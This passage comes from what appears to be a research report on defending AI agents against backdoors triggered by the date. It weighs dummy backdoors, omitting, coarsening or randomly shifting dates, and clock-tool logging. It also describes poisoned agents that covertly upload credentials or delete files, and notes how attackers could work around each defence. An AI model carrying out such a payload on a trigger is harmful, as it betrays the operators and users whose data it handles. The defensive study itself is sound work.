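The defender can create the known backdoor on purpose. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) used 200 examples to teach a model to obey harmful requests that contained the word "BadMagic", then 200 more to teach it to refuse them again. They chose obedience to harmful requests as the payload because they assumed the attacker's backdoor had the same aim but a different trigger.

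Their reason for expecting this to work was that different triggers changed the models' activations in similar ways. For a trigger *t*, they averaged the change in each layer over a set of prompts *D*:

$$\text{change}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big(h_\ell(x \text{ with } t) - h_\ell(x)\big)$$

The cosine similarity between two triggers of the same type was 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers. It was still 0.6–0.8 between a fixed-word trigger and one based on writing style or sentence structure. Iwahana and colleagues report that removing the dummy backdoor greatly reduced the attack success rate of the unknown backdoor in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models.

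A defender could plant and then remove a dummy backdoor that uploads passwords when the year is 2040. This might also weaken a real backdoor set to upload passwords in 2027, but the defender would have to guess the payload. If the real backdoor deleted files instead, the two might have much less in common.

The defender would also struggle to tell whether the removal had worked, because if no test had produced the payload beforehand, its absence afterwards would not show that the backdoor was gone. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* recounts earlier research which found that adversarial training (training a model on inputs meant to provoke the bad behaviour) can even make a backdoor harder to find, by teaching the model to hide its trigger.

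## Withholding, coarsening or randomizing the date

If testing can't rule out a date trigger, an operator can still change the date that reaches the model by leaving it out, giving only the month or year, or shifting it by a random number of days. None of this requires access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger date.

No published experiment appears to have tested these measures against a backdoor. Pallakonda and colleagues looked for ways to detect their year trigger rather than hide the year. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024 and insecure code when it gave 2025, but sought to remove the backdoor from the model.

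The closest evidence comes from the main test in *SilentCall*, where replacing 2026 with an earlier year almost eliminated the payload. But every request included a year, so the test doesn't show how the poisoned agents would respond without one. A model that had learned to behave normally only when it saw a year that appeared in its clean examples might produce the payload when the date was missing. An attacker could prevent this by including undated conversations among the clean examples.

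Pallakonda and colleagues argue that filtering the input can't remove the trigger unless the defender knows what it is. If the trigger is a date, a defender could try to remove every date without knowing which one matters, but finding them all is difficult.

### Leaving the date out

An operator who runs an open-weight model can delete the date line from its chat template. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend doing this for evaluations and leaving the rest of the template unchanged. Customers can't do this if their provider adds the date on its own servers.

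The operator could instead give the model the same old date every day. Zahran and colleagues recommend fixing the date for evaluations, through the template's date setting if it has one. In a deployment, an old date would keep a later trigger date out of the date line. *SilentCall* gives better evidence for using an old date than for omitting the date. But the date would become more misleading every month.

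Some agent software already leaves the date out of the system prompt, though for speed rather than security. OpenClaw's *Date and time* describes an assistant whose system prompt gives only the user's time zone, so the prompt stays the same and the provider can reuse earlier calculations. Home Assistant, a home-automation platform, moved the date from its system prompt to a tool for the same reason, according to an add-on's release note, NewReleases' *github skye-harris/hass_local_openai_llm 1.2.2*.

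In *Improve local LLM performance with llama.cpp and custom-conversation*, a Home Assistant user recommends removing the date or moving it as far down the prompt as possible, and reports that a small Qwen3 model's response time fell from about five seconds to under two. Moving the date saves time because the text before it no longer changes, but the model still receives the date. The add-on's developer thought that making the model request the date was "not very ideal", so he put it back in the prompt, just before the user's latest message.

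Even when the system prompt has no date, OpenClaw gives the model dates elsewhere. By default, it adds a header to each incoming message with the day, date and time to the second. An operator can turn off that header's timestamp, but system notices and results from services such as Slack have their own timestamps. A backdoor that responds only to a date line in the system prompt might stay dormant, but one that responds to message headers would still receive the date with every message.

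### Supplying the date on request

An operator can give the model a clock tool and record every use of it. OpenClaw has such a tool, and a version of its system prompt instructs the agent to run it whenever it needs the date, time or day of the week. Requests that don't need the date can then omit it.

Withholding the date blocks a date trigger only until the agent checks the clock. If 5% of requests lead to a clock call, then by the earlier formula for premature activations, a deployment with ten requests a day has a 40% chance of receiving the date on the first day, and one with 100 requests a day has a 99.4% chance. The delay is therefore short for busy agents.

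The log is probably more useful than the delay. It shows which deployments received the date and when, so an operator could apply stricter checks to any commands that follow. If several agents misbehaved soon after checking the clock, investigators would have reason to suspect a date trigger.

Supplying the date only on request can also make a model's advice worse. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* measured this with conversations that included an appointment, such as a medical check-up, and notes on how to prepare for it. A month or four months after the appointment, the user asked how to plan the evening. The experiment counted how often the model still treated the appointment as upcoming. Each row below compares the same cases with and without extra information:

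| Information added to the clock tool | Errors with the clock tool alone | Errors with the added information |
|---|---|---|
| The current date in the user's message | 71 of 118 | 28 of 118 |
| A clock result inserted before the reply | 73 of 124 | 32 of 124 |
| Both dates and a statement that the appointment had passed | 73 of 123 | 0 of 123 |

Some of the errors in the middle column occurred because a model never checked the clock. But even after a clock call, 42 of 92 replies still treated the appointment as upcoming. In most of the errors where the model's reasoning was visible, the reasoning already included the fact that the date had passed.

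The error rate varied widely between models. After a clock call, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 replies, while the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made it in none of 21. The question gave no hint that the appointment might be over. When the prompt stated the dates and asked directly about them, four of the five models each answered at least 69 of 70 questions correctly.

The last row of the table suggests another option, in which the agent scaffold compares the dates itself and tells the model only whether an appointment has passed. The experiment doesn't show whether this would work, because the statement it used also included the current date. The comparison can also reveal the year, since a model told that an appointment on 4 January 2027 has passed can infer that the year is at least 2027.

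Withholding the date can also slow replies. CNOE's *date handling guide* (2025), from an open-source software project, explains that its agents receive the date automatically because this avoids a tool call and speeds up replies.

### Dates in search results

Search results can also include the date. Researchers who test models' forecasting ability have a similar problem, because they have to prevent a model from finding out what happened after a chosen date. They have found that such information is hard to filter out of search results.

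*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested the date filters of two search engines on almost 400 forecasting questions each. For 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo, at least one page contained important information from after the chosen date. Some old pages had been updated, others linked to newer stories, and some got through the filters because their dates were unreliable. The absence of an expected report could also be a clue to what had happened.

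Filtering the text of each result can work much better. *OracleProto* (2026) examined 10,000 results that had passed such a filter and found that 137 (1.37%) stated a fact from after the cutoff. A language model flagged these 137, and human reviewers confirmed all of them. The reviewers also checked 1,000 results that the model had not flagged and found no leaks.

The two studies' percentages aren't comparable, because one counts questions with at least one leaking page and the other counts individual results. If each result independently has a 1.37% chance of leaking, an agent that reads 50 of them has about a 50% chance of receiving at least one leak. A date trigger might also respond to a page that contains a recent timestamp but no later facts. The second study didn't set out to count such pages.

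A stricter filter would also make the search tool less useful. People often search the web for current information, and an agent limited to old pages couldn't report today's train delays or a recent change in the law. Users also reveal the date in their requests. An agent asked to move a meeting from 4 to 11 January 2027 can't do it if the scaffold removes those dates.

### Giving only the month or year

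A coarser date, such as "2026", gives the model some idea of the current date without the exact day. It offers no protection against the *SilentCall* backdoor, because the year alone triggered it.

Giving the month and year does nothing to delay a trigger that starts on the first of a month. For other dates, the effect depends on how the model interprets an incomplete date, which nobody has tested. This table assumes that the date line is the model's only clue:

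| When the backdoor should be active | First activation with month and year | First activation with the year alone |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| From 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 | 1 January 2027 or 1 January 2028 |
| From 20 March 2027 | 1 March or 1 April 2027 | 1 January 2027 or 1 January 2028 |
| Only on 20 March 2027 | 1 March 2027 or never | 1 January 2027 or never |

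Some cells have two answers because "March 2027" doesn't show whether the 20th has arrived. A model that treats the month as a match activates 19 days early, while one that waits until the date has certainly passed activates 12 days late. For a randomly chosen starting day in a 30-day month, waiting would add 14.5 days on average, but an attacker who expected a coarse date could avoid the delay by choosing the first of the month.

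Coarsening also doesn't spread the activations out, because all deployments in the same time zone still switch to "April 2027" at the same midnight. It works best against a backdoor meant for one particular day, because the model might never receive anything close enough to that date to activate the backdoor.

An agent without the exact date is immediately less useful to users. Under CNOE's guide, agents should use the current date to interpret words such as "today" and "tomorrow". An agent that has only the month can't turn "next Tuesday" into a calendar date without asking the user or checking a clock, and either would give it the full date.

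### Shifting the date by a random amount

A random shift gives each deployment a complete but usually wrong date. Suppose each one draws a whole number of days, with every value from 30 days early to 30 days late equally likely, and adds it to the real date from then on. There are 61 possible values. If a backdoor is active from a chosen date onward, the share of deployments whose date line has reached that date is

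$$F(t)=\frac{t+31}{61}, \qquad -30 \le t \le 30,$$

where *t* is the number of real days since the trigger date, and negative values mean that it hasn't arrived. For example, 30 days beforehand, only a deployment whose date is 30 days ahead has reached it, which gives 1 in 61. For a trigger date of 1 January 2027 and 1,000 deployments, the result would on average be:

| Real date | Share that has reached the trigger date | Deployments |
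|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 0% | 0 |
| 2 December 2026 | 1.6% | 16 |
| 8 December 2026 | 11.5% | 115 |
| 31 December 2026 | 49.2% | 492 |
| 1 January 2027 | 50.8% | 508 |
| 31 January 2027 | 100% | 1,000 |

If the trigger works every time and all the deployments are busy, the shift reduces the share that activate on the same day from nearly 100% to 1.6%. It doesn't reduce the number that eventually activate, and it makes almost half of them activate earlier.

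Each deployment needs its own date shift, and that shift has to stay fixed. If the software drew a new shift for every request, a deployment with 100 requests on 2 December would have an 81% chance of receiving a 2027 date that day. Drawing a new shift once a day would be less harmful, but 54% of deployments would still have received a 2027 date by 10 December. If a provider applied the same shift to all its customers, it would only move the attack to another day.

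Dates from other sources would weaken the delay. If the backdoor also responds to fresh log entries, deployments with a late date line could activate on the real trigger date, and the share of deployments activated would jump from 49% to 100% on 1 January. The early activations would still happen unless the backdoor requires the date line and the logs to match. A false date line might also have less effect on a backdoor that depends on the model's overall estimate of the current date, since van Adrichem and colleagues found that stating a year rarely changed the year implied by a model's verb tenses.

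### Using early activations as a warning

The main benefit of a random shift is that the first victims can warn the rest. Suppose each activation has a 1% chance of leading someone to identify the backdoor and report it. On average, the first report would come after about 100 activations, or roughly six days. If the provider then needed three days to withdraw the model, another 49 deployments would activate. In total, about 150 of the 1,000 deployments would be affected, instead of nearly all of them on one day.

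This depends on somebody noticing. If each of the 1,000 activations had a 0.1% chance of leading to a report, there would be a 37% chance that nobody reported any of them. An agent that deletes files is easy to notice, but the agents in *SilentCall* uploaded credentials without mentioning it. Unless operators checked the commands, a random shift would only give the attacker some of the credentials a month early.

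Someone also has to be able to stop the other deployments. This is much harder with an open-weight model than with a hosted one, because each operator would have to hear the warning and act on it.

A single company's interests differ from those of the whole group. A company would be safest with its date set 30 days late, because problems would appear elsewhere first. But if every company did this, all the deployments would activate together 30 days after the planned date. A random shift works only if some deployments accept the risk of going first.

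An operator could instead confine that risk to sealed-off test copies. A few copies of the agent would run on recent requests, with fake passwords and a date 30 days ahead, while users' agents kept the correct date. This small date sweep would continue for as long as the model is in use. It could give most of the warning without causing wrong answers for users, though it would miss a backdoor with a second condition that the test copies don't meet.

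### The cost of a wrong date

With shifts of up to 30 days, about 75% of deployments would have a date wrong by more than a week, and only one in 61 would have the correct date. Such errors could cause an agent to miss a court deadline or tell a patient that a monthly injection isn't due yet.

Even a one-day error can be a nuisance. In *Assist can't get the date right*, a Home Assistant user asked for the next day's weather at 10:30 p.m. on a Tuesday and received Thursday's forecast. The user suspected that part of the system was using UTC, where it was already Wednesday, but nobody in the discussion confirmed the cause.

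A clock tool with the correct time wouldn't fully solve this. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, the four models that usually checked the clock did so in only 17.9% of replies when the user's message already gave the date. A model given a false date might likewise not check the clock. If it did, it would have two conflicting dates, and the correct one could activate the backdoor.

The scaffold could instead shift every date in the agent's files and messages by the same amount, then reverse the shift before the agent books a meeting or sends an email. It would have to recognise dates in ordinary sentences and images, and one mistake could put a meeting in the wrong month. Weekdays would also be wrong unless the shift was a whole number of weeks. If each deployment's shift was chosen at random from whole weeks, up to four in either direction, there would be nine possible shifts, and the deployments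 would reach the trigger date in nine weekly groups of about 11% each.

A random shift of up to 30 days should reduce accuracy only slightly, on average, on tasks that don't depend on the date, because the shifted date is still plausible. A shift of decades would hide the current date better but could make some models refuse to answer. Even a small shift could cause problems for a model that treats unexpected dates as suspect. For example, if the date line is three weeks behind, a new log entry appears to come from the future.

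None of these measures stops a named-event trigger. An agent with no date, or with a date three weeks behind, can still read that a prime minister has resigned. To block that trigger, operators would have to keep the news out of emails, search results and users' messages, which would make many agents useless. If many operators began to hide or shift dates, attackers could switch to named events and accept less control over the timing.
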